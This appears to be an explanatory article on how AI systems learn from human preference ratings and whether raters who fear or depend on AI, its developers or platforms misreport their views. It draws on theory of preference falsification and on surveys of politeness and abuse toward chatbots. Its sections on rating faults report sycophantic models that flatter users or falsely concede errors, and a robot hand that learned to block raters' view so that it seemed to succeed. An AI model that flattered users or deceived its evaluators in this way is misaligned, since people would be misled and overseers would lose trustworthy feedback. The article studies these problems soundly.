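# Preference learning when human raters fear the AI system they are rating

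## How does an AI system learn from human ratings, and what does it assume about the raters?

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn a person's goals from their choices. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the version that chatbot developers later adopted.

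A rater is anyone whose judgement of an output the developer records, whether a paid annotator, a user or an employee. Learning from ratings relies on raters to report what they think. Raters who feel threatened by the system or depend on it may not do so, because people often misreport their opinion of those who have power over them. Social scientists call this preference falsification, which means stating a preference other than one's own because of the expected social or material consequences. They have studied it at length in citizens of repressive states. Direct evidence about people who rate AI systems is scarce, so much of the argument about them is inference.

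### From comparisons to a trained system

After pre-training, its first and largest stage of training, a language model continues text in the manner of the documents it learned from, including harmful ones. To turn it into an assistant, developers have it produce two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Lambert explains in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that developers ask for comparisons because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Raters of Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced them to lean one way, while the public comparison site LMArena allows ties. Most developers then reduce the rater's response to a pair, with one output chosen and one rejected.

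Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the system tries, but human judgements are slow and expensive. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this model is meant to keep the reward tied to human preferences with fewer human ratings.

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

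P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters choose A over B in 80% of comparisons, the gap that fits is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

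For each label, the reward model computes the probability of the choice the rater made, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. In the example, the average error is smallest when the predicted rate equals the recorded 80%. The procedure fits the recorded choices regardless of the raters' reasons for them. Because the reward model is a large neural network, it also applies what it learned to outputs that nobody has rated.

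In the last step, developers train the AI system itself, which researchers call the policy because it is in effect a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They can then collect new ratings on the improved policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

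Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference labels themselves. This shortens the pipeline but still depends on raters as much, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) extends almost all of its analysis of RLHF raters to DPO.

### The measurement assumption

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from a simple model of how a rater chooses. The rater privately values the two outputs at r(A) and r(B), and chooses A whenever r(A) − r(B) + e is greater than zero, where e is random noise that averages zero and is independent across comparisons. If e follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, this rule produces the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under this model, each label reflects the rater's private preference plus independent noise, so the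 preference can be recovered by averaging out the noise over enough labels.

Casper and colleagues write the collection of feedback in a more general form, y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on the human H, the example x and random noise ε. They assume that the human's desires are consistent with some reward function, which the reward model is meant to recover. The formula has no separate term for what the rater expects to happen after answering. If H included those expectations, fitting the reward model would treat them as part of what the rater wants. Casper and colleagues warn that the framework departs from reality in several ways.

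Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, split the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference about the output, the rating task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Most of the recent debate has been about the third part, since people with different values may disagree for good reasons. A frightened rater may have a clear preference but enter a different one, in which case the first part holds and the second fails. If many raters misreport in the same direction, the third part also fails, because their errors no longer cancel.

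A person's private preference is what they would report if the answer had no consequences for them. Their reported preference is what they do report, and training data contain only reported preferences. The gap between the two is an old objection to revealed preference theory. In the lecture, Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same thing as a preference.

A rater's "preference" is not always a personal taste. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A rater who applies a company's guidelines, for example, is reporting a judgement about the guidelines. The definition still fits all three roles, because in each there is an answer the rater would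 give if the answer had no consequences.

Developers seldom publish tests of the assumption that raters are sincere. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Even agreement would be weak evidence of sincerity, since raters under the same pressure may misreport their preferences in the same way.

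### Where ratings come from today

Much human rating is paid work. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle what they want. They also agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders normally never see. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it still engages crowd workers through data work platforms. Their tasks include selecting preferred outputs, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

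When laypeople cannot judge an answer, developers and researchers turn to specialists, as in the testing of AI answers on mental health. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an OpenAI disclosure under European law, states that the company worked with experienced professionals on data that represent office and professional tasks. It does not mention preference ratings, so it is unclear how much of this work was grading and how much was writing examples.

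Users also rate answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows two side by side and asks which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which give one bit of information per click. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company may train on a chat once the user has sent feedback about it through such a button. Anthropic may also use data from its own employees' work with internal-only models. The summary does not state whether those data include ratings, but they come from people who work for the company that makes the system.

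The remaining source is other AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a set of principles and a model judges outputs against them. The model has no job to lose, but it may have learned its standards from people with jobs at risk. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses human ratings indirectly. In its experiments, which used 200,000 training prompts, a reward model replaced the human raters. The reward model was built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and simulated choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Because it was fitted to real human feedback, any distortion in the original human labels could pass into its choices.

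*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) reported that training methods had moved well beyond human feedback alone and used much synthetic data generated from written specifications, but judged that human feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026) found that most providers depended heavily on RLHF and were not very open about the process. Company documents are consistent with these findings but give limited detail. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic lists preference data in the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 5 but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences.

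None of these documents gives the proportion of training that relies on human ratings. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, so developers can train those skills without human opinions. Lambert describes developers as using preferences when there is no right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may matter less in future, but find it still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Raters' candour matters a good deal in those areas, because a rating there may amount to a complaint about how the system behaves.

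### How fear differs from other faults in ratings

Ratings can be inaccurate for many reasons other than fear, the simplest being that raters sincerely report a mistaken belief. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked model-written summaries with as much time as they liked and still missed over half of the critical errors. In another case, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to block their line of sight, because from that angle they could not tell whether it had grasped the object.

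Careless raters put too little effort into the task. Developers often pay raters per item, which rewards rushing, and some raters hand the work to a chatbot. A careless label is weak evidence of what the rater would have thought after reading properly.

Other raters read the output but have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in a public dataset, PRISM, in which the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44. One rater scored a simple exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The sample is small and the researchers selected it for inconsistency, so the proportion does not apply to ratings in general.

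A frightened rater may have none of these problems. They may read both answers carefully, understand them, firmly believe that one is bad, and still mark it as good. Better instructions and more time would not obviously help, because the rater has already formed the judgment that the developer wants to learn.

Fear pushes ratings in one direction, but some ordinary errors can too. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. A lean in the ratings is therefore not enough to show that raters are afraid; that requires evidence about what they believe would follow from an honest answer.

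Sycophancy is the fault most easily confused with raters' fear, because both produce ratings that are too kind. A sycophantic system seeks human approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

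To test whether human ratings could make AI systems sycophantic, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. OpenAI saw a similar effect in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that these ratings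 had probably amplified the shift, and that the small group of users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it.

When a sycophantic system tells raters what they want to hear, a rater who clicks thumbs-up likes the response, so the reported preference matches the private one. The rating can still mislead because what people enjoy is a poor guide to what is true or good for them. A rater who fears the system gives the rating they think will please it, or whoever they think is watching through it, so the reported preference differs from the private one. Sycophancy and fear can both affect a single rating, and both leave the same entry in the dataset.

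Preference learning treats each label as a rater's private preference plus independent noise. If raters expect an honest low rating to have bad consequences for them, their labels will tend towards whatever seems safe to report, and it is impossible to tell from a label alone whether the rater approved or was being cautious.

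## Why do people misreport what they think of someone powerful?

The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory of preference falsification in the late 1980s to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone, including their leaders. He wrote about citizens and governments, but other researchers have since studied similar behaviour in people answering surveys, whose situation is closer to that of someone rating an AI system.

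### The payoffs of a public statement

According to The New Republic's review of Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, his theory rests on three kinds of utility: intrinsic, reputational and expressive. Intrinsic utility is what a person gets from the outcome itself, such as living under a better government, and it determines their private preference. Reputational utility comes from how others treat them for the views they express. Expressive utility comes from speaking in line with what they believe. *Acceptable Discourse*, a later economic model that uses reputational and expressive utility, points out that a good reputation can bring material benefits as well as approval.

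Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, assumes that each person takes the political outcome as given, because one citizen's statement has almost no effect on who governs. This leaves intrinsic utility out of the decision to speak, so people weigh only their reputation against their integrity, his earlier name for the expressive payoff. A government that most people dislike can keep their public support because anyone who speaks out suffers the full penalty and barely changes the result.

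In the model, x is a person's private preference, from 0 for full support of the ruler to 1 for full support of the opposition. S is the share of people they expect to side with the opposition in public. The payoffs are:

Supporting the ruler: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Supporting the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational payoffs from supporting each side. Each payoff rises with the number of people on that side, because supporters offer each other company and a sense of importance. Both also depend on what the two parties can do for their followers. N is the payoff from integrity, which is larger when a person's public position is closer to their private one.

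Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution left out integrity, so it implied that people would change sides as soon as the rewards favoured the other side. In Kuran's version, people who prefer a ruler more strongly lose more integrity by pretending otherwise. This can explain why supporters of Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, deserted him at different times during the revolution of 1978–79, and why some stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall.

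### How public support can collapse

Because reputation depends on what other people are saying, each person has a threshold share of open critics at which they will also speak out. For example, suppose the reputational payoff of each side equals the share of people expected to be on it, and N(x) = x. If S is the expected share of open critics, a person joins the opposition when S + x is at least (1 − S) + (1 − x), which simplifies to S ≥ 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 speaks out once they expect 10% of people to do so, while someone at 0.2 waits until they expect 80%.

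Suppose a society has ten people of equal influence, with these preferences:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private preference, x | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Threshold | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |

If everyone expects no critics, nobody speaks out and the expectation proves correct. An observer sees ten loyal citizens, A to J, although five of them privately lean towards the opposition. Then a false rumour persuades everyone that one person in ten has turned against the ruler, and A and B speak out. C joins after seeing two critics, then D, and each new critic brings in the next person. Eventually everyone except J publicly opposes the ruler, though nobody's private preference has changed.

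Kuran measures this hidden fragility as the size of the possible shift minus the size of the push needed to start it, and calls the result revolutionary potential. In the example, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while open opposition is zero.

A small difference in one person's views can prevent the collapse. If B's private preference were 0.8, B would wait for a second critic and A would protest alone. A public poll taken before the rumour would give the same result in both societies, and a secret poll would show almost the same average opinion (0.53 against 0.52).

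Weaker incentives for loyalty can have the same effect as the rumour. If the reward for supporting the ruler falls by 0.2, every threshold drops by ten percentage points. A and B then speak out without waiting for anyone, and all ten people end up in opposition. Discontent alone may achieve less. In one of Kuran's examples, where the first person to speak out loses more than here, a fifth of the population has the strongest possible private preference for change and still nobody speaks out. He also cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence.

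After the collapse in the example, persons G, H and I still prefer the old ruler but now pretend to oppose him. Kuran uses this reversal to explain why revolutionary governments persecute people who helped them to power. Iran's Islamic government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had marched against the Shah before victory seemed assured. It had reason to suspect that some of its supporters were insincere but could not easily identify them.

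The Russian Revolution of February 1917 shows that a minor event can trigger a revolution. Rumours of a food shortage had sent many residents of Petrograd, then the capital, to queue in the streets. They met 20,000 workers whose employer had locked them out, off-duty soldiers looking for a distraction, and women marching for Women's Day. Inexperienced troops had replaced the regiments that normally protected the Tsar. These troops broke up when they met the crowd, and the monarchy ended within four days.

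Kuran's evidence that people had been hiding their views is less direct. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, and many later said they had privately resented joining. Kuran's own theory gives reason for some caution about these statements, because they were made after the revolution, when former members had good reason to say they had joined unwillingly.

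### The dictator's dilemma

Falsification also deprives rulers of information about their own position. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following June, the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell, the Tsarina dismissed the general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement". Louis XVI of France thought that his strongest support lay in the middle class, which soon became the backbone of the revolt against him. Opponents were often no better informed. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

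Rulers face what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who punishes criticism learns less about what people want, but permitting it to get better information also lets critics discover how many of them there are. Kuran traces the French and Iranian revolutions largely to an easing of repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts to pre-empt US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. These reforms probably helped the opposition grow by making it easier for Iranians to learn how widely others shared their hatred of the government.

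Secret polling might reduce misreporting if respondents trust it. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies the theory to the fall of communism in eastern Europe, cites an official Czechoslovak bulletin on public opinion. Every issue carried a reminder to pollsters not to share the contents even with friends. This kept the results from the public but didn't assure respondents that the state would not trace their answers. Anyone who relies on reports from people who fear them has a similar problem, and this could include the developer of an AI system that learns from ratings.

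### Silence and false statements

People can also avoid trouble by withholding their opinions, which is called self-censorship. Some of the Shah's senior officials disliked his lavish celebrations of the 2,500th anniversary of the Persian monarchy, but criticised them only among family and close friends. Iranians who joined the Shah's party against their wishes were instead falsifying their opinions, because membership conveyed support they did not feel.

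Refusing to answer and answering falsely distort a survey differently. Suppose 40 of 100 people approve of a ruler and 60 disapprove. If 15 of the 60 falsely claim to approve, the survey will show 55% approval. If the same 15 refuse to answer, it will show about 47%, or 40 of the remaining 85. The researcher can count the refusals and see that something may be wrong, but can't tell the false answers from the true ones.

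When a task requires an answer, raters who would rather withhold their opinion must either reveal it or enter a false one. One example from AI training is the eight-point scale for early Claude models, which had no midpoint.

### When a question becomes sensitive

Kuran's theory describes whole societies. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, offer a way to analyse a single survey question. Sensitivity bias is the gap between the share of people who report a view and the share who hold it, when the sensitivity of the question causes that gap. They argue that it arises for a respondent if and only if four conditions all hold:

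- The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or organisation whose reaction they consider when deciding how to answer.
- They believe that the referent can work out their answer, exactly or approximately.
- They believe that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers that they not answer at all.
- They expect that failing to give the preferred response would impose a cost on themselves or on other people.

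The conditions concern what respondents believe, whether or not those beliefs are correct. People may give false answers to an anonymous survey because they do not trust it, or honest answers to a monitored one because they have not noticed the monitoring. Beliefs can also differ among respondents to the same survey. Blair and colleagues show that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, disagree widely about who sponsors it.

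The referent, the person or group whose reaction the respondent has in mind, may be the interviewer, a spouse in the same room, a colleague within earshot, the survey's sponsor, or a government or armed group that might see the data later. It may even be the respondent, if they would rather not admit the honest answer to themselves. Different referents may want different answers, so the pressures on a single answer can conflict. For example, a view that is shameful in front of an interviewer may win approval from friends.

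Selling a vote is illegal in most countries, so voters may fear prosecution if they admit to it. Some are also ashamed to seem poor enough to need the money. Yet a study in the Philippines found little sensitivity bias when researchers asked about vote selling directly. Its author suggested that voters saw little risk in admitting it because so many people sold their votes or because the authorities rarely enforced the law. If so, one of the four conditions, the expectation of serious consequences, was missing.

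The conditions also distinguish sensitivity from other kinds of error. Someone who forgets whether they voted may give a wrong answer, but not because of how anyone would react to the right one. Blair and colleagues assume that each respondent has a definite view to report or conceal, so their theory does not cover the raters described earlier who seemed to have no real preference.

### Material costs, social image and self-image

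*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of misreporting in surveys, distinguishes three motives for it. People may fear material harm, such as a fine, prosecution or the loss of a job. They may worry about how others will judge them (their social image). They may also be protecting their self-image, by avoiding an answer that conflicts with how they like to see themselves. Questions about crime can raise all three concerns at once. In a Ugandan study that compared answers with official records, 85% of tax evaders did not admit to evading tax.

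Which remedy might work depends on why people misreport. Strong anonymity should reduce material and social concerns if people believe in it, but someone protecting their self-image may misreport even when certain that nobody else will know.

Respondents to online surveys have some reason to doubt promises of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that seemingly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could expose personal information. They also cite an estimate that a five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth together can identify 87% of the US population. A worker who has given a platform these details could reasonably believe someone can trace their answers.

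### Dependence as a form of pressure

People can fear material losses without expecting punishment. Bursztyn and colleagues' examples include losing welfare payments, harming their job prospects, and missing out on future benefits from the researchers themselves. Blair and colleagues count employers, as well as governments, criminals and armed groups, among the authorities people may fear will learn their answers.

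An ordinary staff survey can meet all four conditions. The employer is the social referent. An employee may suspect that managers can identify individual answers, assume that the managers want praise, and expect criticism to affect a promotion or contract renewal. This can happen even if nobody has threatened the employee and the employee does not dislike the employer.

In Kuran's model, threats and benefits of equal value have the same effect, because only the difference between the two reputational payoffs affects the choice. Withholding a benefit worth 0.2 from critics moves their thresholds as far as imposing a penalty worth 0.2. The model doesn't account for people reacting more strongly to one than to the other. It implies that pressure grows with the value of what a person could lose, so an employee with another good job available should be more candid than one without.

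Kuran's *Now out of Never* cites a related argument about whole societies by Hannah Arendt. She argued that communism weakened the ties of family, community, religion and profession, leaving people so dependent on the goodwill of the state that they could not organise against it. Her argument is historical and doesn't measure how much dependence distorts what people say. The events of 1989 also showed that people could revolt despite this dependence.

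### Can the private view itself change?

The model holds private preferences fixed while public statements change. But people who praise a powerful figure may also have come to mean it, and Kuran accepts that this can happen. In *Now out of Never*, he notes that falsification distorts public discussion, which then affects how private preferences develop. People who hear only praise of a government have fewer reasons to doubt it.

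A leader's apparent popularity might change people's opinions, since they may take high ratings as evidence of competence or enjoy agreeing with those around them. High ratings may also lead critics to feign support, and falling ratings may encourage them to stop. An ordinary survey would record the same change in reported support in either case.

*Endogenous Popularity*, by Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), tried to separate these explanations in Russia. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers ran four surveys asking how much people supported the activities of the president, Vladimir Putin. About two-thirds of Russians had recently told pollsters that they supported his activities, so the researchers could truthfully present this figure either as a clear majority or as low by Putin's standards.

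The experiment randomly assigned respondents to three groups. The control group saw only the question, while the other two also saw a message about the president's support. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) give the wording of both messages in a working paper. The positive message stated that two-thirds of Russians supported the president and called this stable support from a strong majority. The negative message stated that "only" two-thirds supported him, the lowest level in recent years.

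| Survey | Respondents | Support in control group | Effect of positive message | Effect of negative message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, face to face, November 2020 | 1,554 | 63% | −2 points | −8 points |
| National, online, June 2021 | 1,503 | 52% | +1 point | −6 points |
| Regional, online, August 2021 | 16,329 | 56% | 0 points | −11 points |
| National, face to face, September 2021 | 1,277 | 67% | −2 points | −7 points |

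The negative message reduced support in every survey, while the positive one had no statistically significant effect. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the positive message may have added little to what people already believed. That explanation is uncertain, since only about 42% of Russians in a December 2021 survey thought most citizens supported the president.

To test whether the fall in support was sincere, the researchers added a list experiment to the large regional survey. After the message, respondents saw a list of political leaders and said how many they supported, but not which ones. Some lists included Putin and others did not. The difference between the average numbers estimates Putin's support without revealing any one person's answer. If the negative message had only made people more willing to admit disapproval, it should have had little effect on this estimate. The message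 lowered the estimate by 12 points, compared with 11 on the direct question.

Buckley and colleagues conclude that people had genuinely changed their minds. The estimate from the list has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. If respondents trusted the list to protect them, falsification cannot explain the whole effect. Falsification could still account for part of the 11-point fall, and the researchers expect that many people's answers reflect both sincere change and social pressure.

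The experiment changed what people believed about Putin's popularity. It is good evidence that private opinion of a powerful figure can move with the apparent opinion of others, even under an authoritarian government. It was not designed to change how afraid people were, so it did not test whether fear alone has the same effect.

The reason people misreport their opinions affects what researchers can learn by protecting respondents. People who have been hiding an opinion may reveal it if they are anonymous, but people who have come to believe their own praise will give the same answer either way.

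## Do the people who rate AI systems fear them or depend on them?

Blair and colleagues argue that a sensitive question distorts answers when respondents have someone's reaction in mind, think that this party can learn their answer, think that it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A rater might have in mind the AI system itself, the company that built it, or the company that pays them or runs the platform they work on. The remedy depends on which of these they have in mind, because hiding ratings from a model does not reassure someone who is worried about their employer.

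The table applies the four conditions to five groups of raters. Its entries are inferred from how each group works with AI. Surveys of the public have measured whether people are polite to chatbots, insult them or rely on them, rather than what people expect to happen after they give a bad rating.

| Group | Whose reaction might they consider? | Could that party learn the rating? | Which rating would it prefer? | What might another rating cost? |
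|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | The platform and its client | Yes, through the worker's account | The one the guidelines or other annotators would give | Pay, or access to future tasks |
| Users with accounts and chat memory | The system or its developer | The developer can; the system can read typed complaints | Unclear, though users may assume praise | Worse answers, or the account |
| People attached to a companion chatbot | The companion | Yes, if they complain in the chat | Praise or affection | A colder companion, or losing it |
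| Workers whom AI manages | The employer or the managing system | Often, through a work login | Probably praise | Worse shifts, tasks or appraisals |
| Staff at AI companies | Managers and colleagues | Often, on internal tools | Mixed: the company needs to hear about faults but also wants to release products | Standing at work |

### Annotators and the platforms that pay them

A platform or contractor usually pays annotators, chooses their next task and decides whether their work is good enough. The model does none of this, so annotators have little reason to fear it. The evidence that they depend on platforms and contractors is much better than any evidence that they fear AI.

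On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients can reject finished work without paying for it. Rejections also lower the worker's approval rate, which many clients use to decide who may take their tasks. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) examined three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. It found that insecure conditions and economic dependence made workers obedient to the instructions. The study covered data work for machine learning in general and did not compare workers' ratings with their private opinions.

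Three of the four conditions therefore hold for many annotators. They have a platform or client in mind, the platform can link each answer to an account, and losing work is costly. It is less clear which answer the client wants. A developer pays for ratings to find out which outputs are better, so it has no obvious interest in praise. But it may check annotators' answers against each other, or against answers prepared by its own staff. An annotator who prefers answer A but expects most colleagues to choose B can protect their pay by choosing B.

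This kind of pressure hides minority opinions. It raises a model's ratings only if annotators think they are expected to praise it. The stress of worrying about money may also affect annotators' judgement, even if they don't deliberately misreport their views.

If platforms use AI models to grade annotators' work, the distinction between the system and the platform could become less clear. Annotators would then have a practical reason to consider what a model would choose, since its grades would affect their income.

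### Are polite users afraid?

Most evidence about fear of the system itself comes from surveys on why people are polite to chatbots. The idea that good manners might save someone from a robot uprising is largely a joke. Scientific American says it has been a running gag since ChatGPT's release, and quotes a December 2022 post teasing people who skip "please" and "thank you" for never having seen a science fiction film. Other versions are closer to a warning, such as Elon Musk's remark, quoted in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?* (Ross, 2026), that a superintelligence might want revenge on people who tortured it.

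Future, the publisher that owns TechRadar, asked people about their reasons in December 2024. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* gives these results:

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 510 | 518 |
| Share who use AI | 51% | 45% |
| AI users who are always polite to it | 67% | 71% |
| Polite users who think it is nice or right | 82% | 83% |
| Polite users who cite a possible AI uprising | 18% | 17% |

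These percentages imply that about 60 people cited an uprising, which is 12% of the AI users in the survey and 6% of all participants.

It is hard to know how many of the 60 meant it. The two reasons add up to 100% in both countries, which suggests that polite users had to choose between them. People who say "please" out of habit, or in the hope of a better answer, would have had no option that fitted well, and some may have picked the funny one. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* covers the same survey and calls the fear tongue-in-cheek. It differs from TechRadar on the numbers, giving 18% as the result of an earlier poll.

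Later writers have repeated the result without adding evidence. Regev (2026), in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, mentions users who admit that their politeness is insurance, but links to TechRadar's article as the source. Regev also describes BadClaude, a joke program that cracks an animated whip over Claude's window. Its developer has promised to count each user's whippings so that robots will know where to take revenge.

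Even a sincere fear of an uprising may not affect ratings, because the rater would also have to believe that some future system could find out how they had rated its predecessor, and would care. Users also give up much less by being polite than by rating falsely. A user can write "thank you, but this is wrong" and then click thumbs-down, which still gives the developer an honest rating.

A British survey from November 2026 found almost the same level of politeness. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) adds that some people apologise. People can say "thank you" out of habit, kindness or fear, so the figure does not indicate how many are afraid. Experiments on politeness towards computers, described in a later section, can separate these motives better.

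### A third of users have sworn at a chatbot

About a third of the US users in an analysis by the company Searchable had sworn at or insulted an AI chatbot, according to a Taiwanese news report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). Searchable analysed millions of anonymous messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots between September 2025 and September 2026.

Most of the hostility was a reaction to poor work. In 52% of the hostile messages, the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Many of these users were therefore giving frank negative feedback in the chat, where the system could read it. A user who feared reprisal would have taken a greater risk by typing an insult than by clicking a thumbs-down button.

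This is the best evidence here that many ordinary users do not fear chatbots, because it records what people did. But the other two-thirds may have been satisfied, well-mannered or cautious, and the messages don't show which. Some users may also have lost their temper first and worried about it later.

TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports on a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which most people had cursed at a chatbot at least once and still said thank you. Because the same person can be both rude and polite, politeness is a weak sign of fear and rudeness is a weak sign of lasting confidence.

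Coverage of Searchable's report may have given readers a reason for caution. 葉 reports that chatbots solved the user's problem in 24% of cases with insults and 35% without. A harder problem could cause both the insult and the failure, so the comparison cannot show that rudeness made the answers worse. Yet the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reported in *Огромное количество людей оскорбляет ИИ* that the research had proved a direct harmful effect. A reader who believes this will expect rudeness to lead to worse answers, and may expect the same of criticism.

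Experiments on the wording of prompts have given mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* summarises two of them. In 2024, Ziqi Yin and colleagues tested tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. Impolite prompts often lowered performance, but extra courtesy did not reliably improve it. In 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar gave ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in different tones, ten times each. Its average score was 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite. Neither experiment examined the consequences of a low rating.

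### Memory, accounts and Anthropic's rule on abuse

A user may wonder whether a complaint will affect their next conversation. Some chatbots have persistent memory, which carries information from one chat to another. EconoTimes notes that Claude has this as an option, and that Anthropic may separately use consumer chats to improve future models under certain conditions, such as the user's permission.

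These features make it more reasonable to believe that the system can learn of a complaint, at least one typed into a chat. Storing a click on a rating button, however, does not by itself place it in the model's memory. Few users are likely to know exactly what the model can access, so their ratings will depend on what they assume.

Users may also worry about the company. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, which took effect on November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the ban as covering "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban applies only to extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing or research.

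The main response is mild. Claude can end a conversation on Claude.ai and in the programming tool Claude Code, but EconoTimes notes that the user can then start another. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) points out that users may still call Claude useless after it makes a mistake, and that the ban's wording does not mention closing accounts. However, under its *Usage Policy* (2026) as a whole, Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn users, limit their access or end it if it suspects one.

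An honest low rating clearly falls outside the ban. The rule could still affect ratings if people know it only from headlines about a crackdown on bullying. A user who has just sworn at Claude might hesitate to click thumbs-down, because feedback can give Anthropic permission to train on the chat and so a reason to keep it. This is a guess. Testing it would require a survey of users' beliefs about the rule, preferably with a comparison group who had never heard of it.

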